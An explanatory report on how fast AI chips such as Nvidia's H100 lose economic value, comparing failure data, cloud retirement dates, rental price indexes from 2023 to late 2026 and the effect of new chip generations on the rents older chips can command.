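# How fast AI chips lose economic value: rental prices, resale prices and new chip generations

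## How can a rental price show how long a chip lasts?

AI accelerators are chips designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of the ones in data centers are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, which releases a new generation roughly every two years. The P100 and V100 date from the 2010s. The A100 (Ampere) followed in 2020, then the H100 and H200 (Hopper) and the B200 and B300 (Blackwell). Rubin is next. Each generation does the same work more cheaply than the one before, so an older chip can lose most of its value while it still works.

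Many of the companies that use these chips rent them by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. The owners are mostly hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave or Lambda whose main business is renting out GPUs. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) estimates that an H100 from the second half of 2023 cost its owner about $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. Owners therefore care a good deal about how many years of rent will follow. So do lenders, some of whom now accept the chips as collateral, as *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes.

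How long a chip lasts can mean at least three things. Its physical life runs until it fails and the owner has to replace it. Its book life is the number of years over which the owner spreads its cost in the accounts (six is common among the large cloud providers). Its economic life is the time for which it earns more than it costs to keep running, or more than a replacement would earn in its place. People often use evidence about one of these lifespans in arguments about another, and they misuse failure figures this way the most.

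### Failure and retirement

The usual figure for GPU failures is 9% a year, which McNulty cites and converts to about 50 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. It comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models. Meta's engineers logged 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. They attributed 148 of these to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Those 220 events amount to 1.3 per hundred chips in 54 days, or about 9 per hundred chips a year.

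But the events are stoppages of a training job. The GPUs in such a job work in lockstep, so a fault in one chip can force the whole job to restart, and that chip may be working again soon afterwards. Zeoli, who makes this objection, notes that most GPU memory errors clear up once the system swaps in a spare row of memory and restarts. Meta's engineers needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days. Separate events may also involve the same chip. In a later run on 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026).

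*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports GPU replacements on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Delta's operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days, or 0.36% a year, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.82% a year. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors over the same 895 days, so critical errors can far outnumber replacements.

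Six cards is a tiny sample. With only two replacements, a standard 95% interval for the H100 rate runs from about 0.1% to 3% a year. The chips also ran under fairly easy conditions. Average utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and liquid cooling kept both at around 40°C. The count also starts after a shakedown period in which the operators removed bad hardware. The H100s were a variant that shares a module with an Nvidia CPU, which may affect reliability. A neocloud that runs its chips hard could well see a higher rate. Still, the top of that interval is a third of the 9% figure.

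GPUs can have serious hardware problems. Titan, an older supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, needed three rounds of repairs to its GPU assemblies and circuit boards, and *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* links the chips' reliability closely to how well the machine removed heat. Titan still lasted nearly seven years. Its successor, Summit, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and the blogger Goedecke looked for signs of wholesale replacement there and found none. Even second-hand V100s can keep working. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a 128-GPU cluster from them and ran it for a year, after stress-testing the cards and setting aside 10% extra as spares.

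Cloud providers publish most of their chip retirement dates. Google began offering the P100 on its cloud, in a test version, on 21 September 2017, according to AIwire's *Google Joins Rush to Nvidia Cloud GPUs* (2017), and Google Cloud lists the chip's shutdown date as 15 September 2026, almost nine years later. Microsoft dropped the P100 from its Azure cloud three years sooner, on 6 September 2023, according to its *Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*. For the V100, Microsoft set a retirement date of 30 September 2025, about eight years after the chip's launch, then extended it in several regions, with the last extension running to June 2026. Google's shutdown list did not include the V100 as of September 2026.

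Wear is a poor explanation for a three-year gap between two clouds with the same chip. In its V100 notice, Microsoft steers customers to H100 machines because they have more memory bandwidth, better networking and faster storage. Software support also runs out. Zeoli notes that Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its CUDA programming tools in August 2025.

These dates are limited evidence because they show how long a cloud offered a *type* of chip, and any given card may have arrived late or left early. Cao and colleagues put a card's typical stay in a data center at only about three years, in line with warranty periods. A cloud can still offer that type of chip for longer, because it can remove cards gradually over several years before it shuts down the last machine. Most of the cards it removes still work.

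### From rent to lifetime

So the thing to look at is what the chip earns. To its owner, a chip is worth the sum of its future rents minus the cash costs of running it, with later years discounted because money later is worth less than money now:

```
value = sum over years t = 1 to T of (rent in year t − cash cost in year t) / (1 + r)^t
```

Here r is the owner's yearly discount rate, and T is the last year in which rent exceeds cash cost. Any resale or scrap value at the end would be added to this total. The formula leaves out the purchase price because the owner has already spent it. Even an owner who paid far too much does better renting the chip out than switching it off, as long as the rent covers power and data-center space. The chip's economic life ends when the rent no longer covers those costs. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) gives the same end point, stating that if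 the electricity and cooling for an H100 cost more than the market pays for its output, the chip's residual value approaches zero, regardless of its depreciation schedule.

Suppose the rent starts at R dollars an hour and falls by a steady fraction d each year, while the cash cost stays at c. After T years the rent is R(1 − d)^T. Setting that equal to c and taking logarithms gives the life:

```
T = ln(R/c) / −ln(1 − d)
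```

Zeoli puts the cash cost of an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, roughly $0.05 for power and $0.36 for colocation (rented data-center space), and uses the same $0.40 for the H100. The H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. With R = $8 and c = $0.40, the rent has to fall by a factor of 20 to reach the cash cost, and ln 20 is about 3.0. The chip therefore lasts 3.0/0.693, or about 4.3 years, if rents halve every year, and 3.0/0.329, or about 9 years, if they fall by 28% a year.

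Both rates come from the H100's rental history. Rents fell from about $8 in 2023 to about $2 at the low end in 2025, halving twice in two years. They then rose, and Zeoli puts the spot price at $2.75 in mid-September 2026, an average fall of 28% a year since 2023. In mid-2025, an analyst using this calculation would have estimated the chip's total life at about four years; in September 2026, the estimate would have been about nine.

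The estimated life depends more on d than on the cash cost or idle time. The $0.40 cost is probably a bit low for an H100, which draws more power than an A100, but doubling it to $0.80 shortens the life by only one year if rents halve yearly, and by about two years at the slower rate. If customers rent the chip for only 70% of hours, as Zeoli assumes, and the owner pays the $0.40 around the clock, the break-even rent rises to $0.57 and the two lives shrink to 3.8 and 8 years.

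Rents don't fall steadily, as the formula assumes, and H100 rents have risen for long stretches. The formula also leaves out the option of replacing the old chip with a better one. An owner who is short of power may remove a chip that is still profitable to make room for a newer one.

### Which rent?

R and d have to be estimated from rental prices, and an hour on an H100 has several. The list price is what a provider posts on its website. In July 2026, list prices ran from $1.38 to $12.29 an hour, with Google at about $11.06, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). The spot or on-demand price is the price of renting now with little or no commitment, and for many providers it is the same as the list price. The contract price is an hourly rate agreed for a fixed term, often a year or more and often with part of the money paid up front.

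Most of the money in GPU rental is in contracts. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a market in which most rentals run for at least six months, and AI labs sign for four or five years to lock in tens of thousands of GPUs at a time. Buyers and sellers negotiate these deals privately, so contract prices are much harder to see than on-demand prices. But a provider typically changes its on-demand rate only when utilization gets too low or too high, so posted prices tend to lag behind the contract market.

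Posted and contract prices can differ greatly. For the second half of 2023, SemiAnalysis gives an average of $6.62 for its composite H100 index, which relies heavily on posted prices, against $2.65 to $3.30 for a one-year contract. The $8 in the worked example was a price for renting at short notice during a shortage, and a customer who could commit for a year paid less than half of it. Comparing that $8 with a later contract price would count the gap between the two markets as depreciation. The two series can also move differently. Between January and March 2026, the composite hardly changed ($2.82, then $2.80), while one-year contracts rose from $1.50–2.05 to $2.00–2.70. On-demand H100s had sold out by then, so nobody could rent at some of the posted prices.

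Several companies condense rental prices into indexes, using different kinds of data. SemiAnalysis has two H100 series, a one-year contract index and an hourly composite. For the contract index, it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month, reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and checks the result against transactions. For the composite, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, it collects prices from clouds and marketplaces, gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds, rejects implausible jumps, and gradually blends in the contract survey. The resulting series is smooth and may fluctuate less than actual market prices.

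Silicon Data's daily H100 index uses prices from rental platforms, adjusted for differences between H100 configurations. The company had 3.5 million price points when it announced the index (Silicon Data, 2025). CF Benchmarks (2026) publishes the rules for a narrower index, which covers on-demand prices for one version of the H100 at neoclouds. Ornn, a start-up, uses completed rentals. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports the companies' claim that Ornn's index is the first to use only transactions. Each approach has an obvious limitation. Surveys reach private contracts but depend on what people choose to report. Listings are plentiful but give only asking prices. Transactions show what renters actually paid, but only for the deals that the index maker can see.

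All of these companies also have something to sell. SemiAnalysis sells research and a fuller version of its price data, helps AI labs find GPUs, and arranges some of the deals. It therefore sees contracts that outsiders don't, but it also has a stake in a busy market, which could bias predictions such as the one it made in early 2026 that rents were more likely to rise than fall. Silicon Data sells datasets to hedge funds and asset managers, according to its entry at Neudata, a catalogue of data for investors. Ornn runs an exchange that matches buyers and sellers of computing time, as its co-founder told the technology broadcaster theCUBE. The exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange plans futures on Ornn's index, and the trading firm FalconX has already traded a swap on it. A company in Ornn's or Silicon Data's position gains when people trust and trade on its number, but has no equally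 clear reason to want that number high or low. The claim that its number is *the* price of computing therefore probably warrants the most caution.

Two measures of H100 rental prices differed widely in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which does not name who compiled them. An index of completed rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October. The provisional median advertised on-demand rate for 12–18 October was $3.53, or 29% higher, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. EconoTimes cautions against comparing the two directly because they cover different data and periods. Some gap is to be expected anyway, because the transaction index gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers presumably get discounts. The median of listings also counts an expensive offer that nobody rents as much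 as a cheap one in high demand.

The 79-cent difference changes d, and therefore the estimated life. The calculation again starts from $8 in the summer of 2023, with the same $0.40 cash cost. If the H100's rental price had fallen to $2.74 by October 2026, the average decline was about 28% a year and the formula gives a life of 9 years. If it had fallen only to $3.53, the decline was about 22% a year and the life is almost 12 years.

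## What happened to the price of renting an H100?

H100 rental prices fell for about two years after the 2023 shortage, reached a low in the second half of 2025, and rose again in 2026. The size of the fall and the rise depends on the type of price, with short-notice prices falling the most.

### The fall, 2023 to 2025

The H100 arrived in March 2023. Cheah's *$2 H100s* reports that rents started at about $4.70 an hour and went above $8 during that year's shortage. Nvidia had pitched the chip to data-center owners by projecting that it would rent for $4 an hour for four years. By early 2024 several providers were charging about $2.85, and by August customers could rent a few H100s for days or weeks at auction for $1 to $2 an hour.

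Those auctions were the cheapest corner of the market. SemiAnalysis follows the same types of price over time, in dollars per GPU-hour:

| Period | Composite of posted and contract prices | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 3.60 | 2.70–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
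| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |

Between late 2023 and October 2025, the composite fell by 57%, and the midpoint of the one-year contract range fell by 43%, from about $2.98 to $1.70 an hour. The 2023 contract prices may be less certain than they look. Cheah recalls providers asking $4 or more that year for three- to five-year commitments, typically with at least half paid up front. Longer commitments usually have lower hourly rates, so those prices are hard to reconcile with one-year deals at around $3.

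The big clouds cut their list prices too. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that Amazon lowered its H100 rates by about 44% in June 2025. That cut was probably a large part of the SemiAnalysis composite's drop from $3.34 in the second quarter to $2.79 in July, since the composite gives hyperscalers extra weight. But the research firm TrendForce, summarizing a Financial Times article, says Amazon and the other hyperscalers kept their rates largely unchanged in 2025 while new, smaller competitors pulled the average down. Despite this conflict over Amazon, both accounts say that new, smaller competitors entered the market, and Crosley cites a count of more than 300 new H100 providers in 2025.

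Cheah attributes the steep fall in rents partly to late deliveries. At the height of the shortage, customers waited six months or more for H100s, and many start-ups paid in advance for multi-year reservations to train their own models. By the time the chips arrived, Meta and others had released open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) that were good enough for most purposes. Adapting one of these usually takes four servers or fewer, whereas training a model from scratch takes 16 or more. This left the start-ups with GPU time they didn't need, which they resold through marketplaces for whatever price they could get.

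Cheah estimated that more than 50 training clusters of 16 or more servers existed, while fewer than 50 teams worldwide were in the market for one at any time. These are one person's rough numbers, and Cheah co-founded a company that runs open models on GPUs and benefits from low GPU prices. But SemiAnalysis also describes a market with plenty of spare capacity before late 2025, in which providers cut prices to keep their chips in use before the next generation arrived. Most of the fall in the composite came before Blackwell chips were widely available, so obsolescence explains at most part of it, although some owners may have cut prices early because they expected Blackwell.

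### The rise, late 2025 to autumn 2026

Prices for one-year H100 contracts rose first, from a low of $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to above $2 by late January 2026 and $2.35 in March, an increase of almost 40%. On-demand H100s sold out in February. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 Hopper GPUs, half the providers it asked had none left. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

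Rents for newer chips rose faster. The venture investor Tunguz reports that Ornn's spot index for the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, and that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% that spring and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. The B200 index reached $6.11 on 30 May, then fell. In June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi thought it unlikely to regain that high, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). By 7 September it had passed that high and stood at $6.75.

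Ornn's spot price for the H100 also rose 22% in August, from $2.69 to $3.28, while the H200 reached $4.56 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). But the gain may not have lasted. EconoTimes quoted a neocloud transaction index price of $2.74 for the H100 in mid-October. If that was Ornn's index or a similar one, the H100 had lost nearly all of its August gain by then, while H200 and B200 rents were still rising toward their November peaks.

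Short deals also gained more than long ones. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-center companies earn per megawatt of capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt a year, compared with $9.7 million to $18.7 million for the five-year contracts in the comparison. Part of the gap may come from timing, since companies negotiated some of the long contracts before rents rose much. Still, an owner who had locked in a five-year price got little benefit from the 2026 spike.

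SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use far more computing than chatbots. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter, and use of open-weight models and image and video generators also grew quickly. AI labs also renewed their existing H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips did not return to the market.

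Supply problems made the shortage worse. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for DDR5, a standard type of server memory, were heading for about five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped planned clusters. Demand seems to have come first, because H100 rents were already firming in late 2025, before memory prices made their steepest jump in January. By September, companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell chips were also renting H100s instead, according to 정.

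Open-weight models appear in the explanations for both turns. They lowered demand for GPUs in 2024 because start-ups stopped training their own models, and raised it in 2026 because so many companies were running open-weight ones. Cheah had noted both effects in 2024, when the loss of training work was the larger one. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives cost as a reason for the later growth. At a given level of ability, it found, the cheapest open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one.

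Tunguz suggests a more specific cause, noting that jumps in B200 rents since September 2025 have coincided with or followed major model releases. This is weak evidence, because labs release major models so often that a price jump in almost any month would fall near a release.

Limited lending for new supply is another partial explanation, but it fits the summer of 2026 better than the start of the rise. In a July SemiAnalysis report, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) call financing one of the most significant obstacles to new capacity. Lenders wanted a long contract, usually for five years, backed by a hyperscaler or similarly creditworthy company, and were reluctant to finance anything else. That left few GPUs for customers who wanted short rentals, which may be one reason short-term rents rose so much. But lenders had been this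 cautious from the start, so they had hardly pulled back. The report also identifies chip production as the main constraint in early 2026, when H100 rents were already climbing.

Credit tightened later. In September, The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* described interest rates rising as investors grew more skeptical. New clusters take months to finance and build, so tighter credit would mostly affect supply in 2027.

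### The November dip

In the week of 23 November, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX, a large-scale GPU rental provider, had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, roughly what Anthropic and Google pay for bulk rentals. It also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), reprinted from the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe, gives these details. Neither company had confirmed the reports, and Anthropic's reasons were unclear, according to *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (自由時報, 2026). Anthropic's share prospectus shows that the fixed terms of some of Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

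SpaceX was offering the H200s to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's current price of $6.53. Some discount is expected, because a bulk offer for delivery months later normally costs less than a short rental that starts today. The $5 price was still higher than the H200's spot price in early September.

Ornn's indexes of completed deals also fell. By about 24 November, the B300 had fallen 24% from its mid-October peak to $10.87. The H200 had fallen 16% since 11 November, and the B200 had fallen 9% since 8 November to $9.07. The B200 index was still 48% higher than in late August.

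Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied on 28 November that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, that some tightly connected clusters were getting significantly more expensive, and that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). The claim about smaller deployments agrees with the SemiAnalysis report. The rest may well be true, because training a large model requires many chips with fast links between them. But Musk was speaking as a seller, and SpaceX's average could also rise because it was renting out more new chips and fewer old ones, with no change in the price of either.

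The H100's implied rental price rose 2.1% in the week to 28 November, reaching $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H200 and B200 also rose that week, to $6.88 and $9.52, and only the B300 fell.

In early December the B200 rented for $8.92 an hour on Ornn's index, up from $6.38 three months earlier, according to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. SemiAnalysis put the price at $6.62, up from $5.52, and a new index from S&P's Platts put it at $8.24. The SemiAnalysis figure may be lower because providers are slow to change posted prices.

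One likely cause of the dip is a new US rule that stops Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers. This should free some chips for other customers (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). The head of one neocloud told TechCrunch that perhaps a gigawatt of computing capacity would return to the market, which is a lot but probably too little to cause a severe glut. Ornn's head of markets called the resulting fall in on-demand prices a one-time drop, and Silicon Data's head of research saw no effect on demand. Both companies' businesses depend on GPU trading, but H100, H200 and B200 prices rose in late November, which fits what they said.

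However, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload rented servers they didn't need. Resold reservations helped bring rents down in 2024. JPMorgan also estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh.

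Demand may be weakening too. AI companies charge customers by the token, a small chunk of text. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) notes that token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose. In Ornn's data, Anthropic's average price per million tokens almost halved, from $1.46 in late August to $0.75 in late November. A company that rents GPUs to sell tokens can absorb both changes only if it gets many more tokens out of each GPU-hour or had a wide margin to begin with.

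Customers would also have to buy many more tokens to keep total spending growing. Figures from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, suggest that spending barely grew from August to October. Its customers' token spending rose 42% in July, 1.5% in August and September combined, and 1.65% in October. Growth then picked up, and spending in the week to 15 November was 12% higher than a month before.

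It is too early to call November a turning point, because the B200's price drop in June looked similar and lasted only a few months. But the case for a longer decline is stronger this time, because servers are idle and spending has slowed in addition to the price falling.

### How fast is that per year?

The yearly rate of decline depends heavily on the dates and the type of price:

| Price | Start | End | Average decline per year |
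|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice peak to low-end price | $8, summer 2023 | $2, mid-2025 | 50% |
| Short-notice peak to spot price | $8, summer 2023 | $2.75, September 2026 | 28% |
| SemiAnalysis composite | $6.62, late 2023 | $2.84, October 2025 | 34% |
| SemiAnalysis composite | $6.62, late 2023 | $2.80, March 2026 | 30% |
| One-year contract, midpoint | $2.98, late 2023 | $1.70, October 2025 | 24% |
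| One-year contract, midpoint | $2.98, late 2023 | $2.35, March 2026 | 9% |

The 50% and 28% figures are the least reliable because each compares the $8 shortage price with a later price from a different series. The rate of decline also depends on the start date. From the original $4.70 in March 2023 to $2.95 in November 2026, the price fell only about 12% a year, though this comparison also mixes series.

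Comparing like with like removes that problem, but the result still depends on the end date. For one-year contracts, extending the period by five months lowers the estimated yearly decline from 24% to 9%. With a cash cost of $0.40 an hour, the formula for a chip's economic life gives about seven years at a 24% decline and about 21 years at 9%. The 21-year estimate is too long to use for planning. The 9% figure also depends on 2023 contract prices, which are uncertain. If a typical contract cost $4 an hour then, the decline to March 2026 was about 20% a year.

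The 50% rate probably overstates how quickly the H100 loses value, because it is measured from a shortage to a glut. Between the shortages of summer 2023 and late November 2026, the short-notice price fell by about 26% a year, which is a fairer measure. That measure is still imperfect, because the H100 was the most sought-after chip in 2023, and by 2026 many customers were renting it because they couldn't get a Blackwell.

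## Does a new Nvidia generation make the last one obsolete?

A new Nvidia generation hasn't yet made the last one obsolete, at least for chips already in data centers. Blackwell has been in full production since early 2025, and in late November 2026 a Hopper H100 still rented for about seven times its cash cost. But sales of new Hopper chips collapsed, and the shortage of newer chips that has supported H100 rents may not last.

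### Nvidia's release plan

Nvidia now plans a release every year, which it calls an "annual rhythm" (*GTC 2025*, 2025). New designs alternate with improved versions of existing ones, so a full new generation still comes about every two years. Chief executive Jensen Huang presented the schedule at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, in March 2025. The planned dates up to Rubin Ultra and the speeds below come from *GTC 2025 recap* (Lockwood, 2025). Speeds are in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations a second) at the low precision that suits running AI models.

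| Chip | Planned release | Announced peak speed | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Second half of 2024 | 10 | In full production by March 2025 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Second half of 2025 | 15 | Outsold the B200 by autumn 2025 |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 50 | Shipping |
| Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | 100 | Due in 2027 |
| Feynman | 2028 | – | Due in 2028 |

Nvidia has roughly kept to this plan so far. By the autumn of 2025, systems with the B300 brought in about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*. Rubin followed a year later. Its sales in the quarter that ended on 25 October, reported in Shilov's (2026) *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, made up a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Hyperscalers got their Rubin systems running in about a month, half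 the time they needed for Blackwell, according to Kerravala's (2026) *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

Ordinary customers may not be able to get a new chip until long after its release. At GTC in 2025, Lockwood noticed that the big technical sessions were about Blackwell, while small AI companies and GPU rental firms talked about the H100 and H200, and scientists mostly about the A100. Lockwood guessed that Blackwell might take another year to reach the broader market. If Rubin spreads at a similar pace, most of its effect on older chips' rental prices is still to come.

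### "You couldn't give Hoppers away"

Huang made his best-known remark about old chips in the same keynote. He reminded the audience of an earlier prediction that "when Blackwell starts shipping in volume, you couldn't give Hoppers away", according to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. He called himself "the chief revenue destroyer" and joked that his sales staff wanted him to stop. He conceded that "There are circumstances where Hopper is fine", though not many.

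The joke rests on an argument about electricity. A data center can draw only so much power, so its income depends on how many tokens it can sell per megawatt. In Huang's example, Hopper chips produced up to 2.5 million tokens a second per megawatt if customers were willing to wait, and far fewer if they wanted quick answers. He put Blackwell's advantage at 25 times for the same power, and 40 times for a reasoning model, which generates many extra tokens while working out its answer.

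Lockwood reads a much smaller gain off the same slides, from about 2 million tokens a second per megawatt for Hopper to 9.2 million for Blackwell at the same response speed, a factor of 4.6. In Lockwood's account, the figures of 25 and 40 come from multiplying throughput by response speed, which counts the improvement twice. This seems about right, since the square root of 25 is 5, close to 4.6. At Huang's price of $10 per million tokens, a megawatt of Hopper would earn more than $500 million a year and a megawatt of Blackwell more than $2.5 billion.

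No one earns close to the Hopper figure. In November 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, gave the example of a one-gigawatt data center that takes in nearly $50 billion a year, or about $50 million per megawatt. That is less than a tenth of the Hopper figure, even though a new site would presumably use much faster chips. Lockwood's main objection is that Huang's chart left out the cost of the hardware, which an owner needs to know to decide whether to replace a chip.

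Huang's remark was a fairly accurate forecast of demand for new Hoppers. He was talking to people who were "still looking to buy a Hopper", and in the quarter that ended in October 2025, Hopper brought in only about $2 billion of Nvidia's $57 billion in revenue. But VectorShift, summarizing that quarter's earnings call, reports that the Blackwell, Hopper and even Ampere chips already installed were fully utilized.

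Nvidia has since emphasized how long its chips last. In March 2026 Huang called their useful life "incredibly high" and said cloud prices for Ampere were rising, according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026). In November Kress said customers were renewing long Hopper leases at up to twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since launch (东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026)). The renewal figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show the typical renewal price.

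In December 2025, Princeton CITP objected that if demand for old chips were strong, rents should reflect it. Rents were then far below their peak, at about $2.10 an hour for the H100 and $1 for the A100. They rose in 2026, so the objection no longer holds for now.

Nvidia has a commercial reason for each message. In 2025 it had Blackwells to sell. By mid-2026, according to *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model* (Sweezy, 2026), it was also offering some cloud companies credit support in return for a share of their revenue. It therefore now has a direct interest in what its chips earn years after the sale. Yet it still advertises Blackwell as cutting the cost per token by up to 10 times. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Shows Blackwell Slashing AI Inference Costs By 10X With Open Models* interprets that pitch as also aimed at owners of "perfectly functional Hopper machines".

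These claims are compatible. If there aren't enough new chips to meet demand, the old ones can stay fully rented even though the new ones can do the same work far more cheaply.

### The new chip's rent as a ceiling

Suppose a customer can rent either an H100 or a B200 and cares only about the cost per token. The customer won't pay more for the H100 than the same work would cost on the B200, so

```
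rent of old chip ≤ rent of new chip / s
```

where s is the number of times faster the new chip is. When new chips become scarce their rent goes up, and the ceiling for old chips goes up with it.

A September 2026 study by Ornn gives enough information to estimate s. For one test model, it puts the computing cost of a million tokens at $0.16 on a B200 and $0.26 on an H100. Ornn's spot prices at about that time were $6.38 and $3.28 an hour. So the B200 was producing about 40 million tokens an hour and the H100 about 12.6 million, which makes s about 3.2. (Ornn's other test cases give values from 2.6 to 3.5.)

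| | B200 rent | Ceiling for the H100 | Actual H100 rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | $2.31 | $0.72 | $2.00–2.70 (one-year contract) |
| Early September 2026 | $6.38 | $1.99 | $3.28 |
| Late November 2026 | $9.52 | $2.98 | $2.95 |

In March the H100 rented for about three times its ceiling. The faster B200 cost the same, $2.31, so presumably most customers couldn't get one or hadn't yet adapted their software to it. The March row also compares a spot price with a contract price. By late November the H100 was almost exactly at its ceiling, but that match is partly luck, since it depends on the speed estimate used. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts Blackwell at four to five times the H100's speed, which would lower the November ceiling to between $1.90 and $2.38.

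Between September and late November, the B200's rent rose by about half while the H100's fell by 10%. The H100 had been expensive for the work it did, but it became about fairly priced, mostly because the B200 got more expensive.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of when the H100 would stop being worth running. With s at 3.2, its ceiling falls to the $0.40 cash cost when the B200 rents for $1.28, which is 87% below the late November price. Rubin could push the ceiling that low sooner, because its announced peak speed is five times the B200's. If all of that speedup carried over to token output, a Rubin chip would be about 16 times as fast as an H100, and the H100 would be barely worth running once customers could freely rent a Rubin for $6.40 an hour. Rubin's real advantage in generating text is probably smaller, because the chip has to read the model from memory for each new token, so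 its speed also depends on memory bandwidth.

### When power is the limit

An owner with no spare electricity has a different decision to make. The H100s may be profitable, but they occupy power that newer chips could use. The owner should replace them if

```
new income per megawatt − yearly cost of new chips > old income per megawatt
```

Power costs roughly cancel out, since both sets of chips use the same megawatt.

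Huang's keynote example had 45,000 Hopper GPUs in 100 megawatts, or 450 per megawatt. Fully rented at $2.95 an hour each, those 450 GPUs earn $11.6 million a year. According to VectorShift, Huang has valued Nvidia's Blackwell equipment at about $30 billion per gigawatt, or $30 million per megawatt. Spread over five years at 10% interest, that is $7.9 million a year. To justify replacing the Hoppers, the new chips therefore have to earn more than $19.5 million per megawatt a year, enough to cover the equipment and the lost Hopper revenue.

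The roughly $40 million from CoreWeave's short contracts is well above that threshold, but the $9.7 million to $18.7 million from five-year contracts is below it. The H100's rent probably won't stay at $2.95 for five years, though. Ornn's analysts price a five-year H100 rental at 60% of the one-month rate. If the H100's rent averages 60% of $2.95, the threshold falls to $14.9 million, and only some of the five-year contracts would justify the swap.

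This leaves out building work, equipment from other suppliers and income lost during the changeover, all of which favor keeping the H100s. It also leaves out the resale value of the old chips, which favors replacing them.

Huang's version of the argument favors replacement much more strongly, because it assumes that income rises in proportion to tokens. If Blackwell earns 4.6 times as much per megawatt, the extra income is 3.6 times what the H100s earn, and replacement pays if that extra income exceeds $7.9 million per megawatt. The H100s need to earn only $2.2 million per megawatt, or $0.56 an hour per chip, for that to happen. Oddly, a higher H100 rent strengthens the case for removing H100s, because it means that tokens are expensive and each megawatt is worth more.

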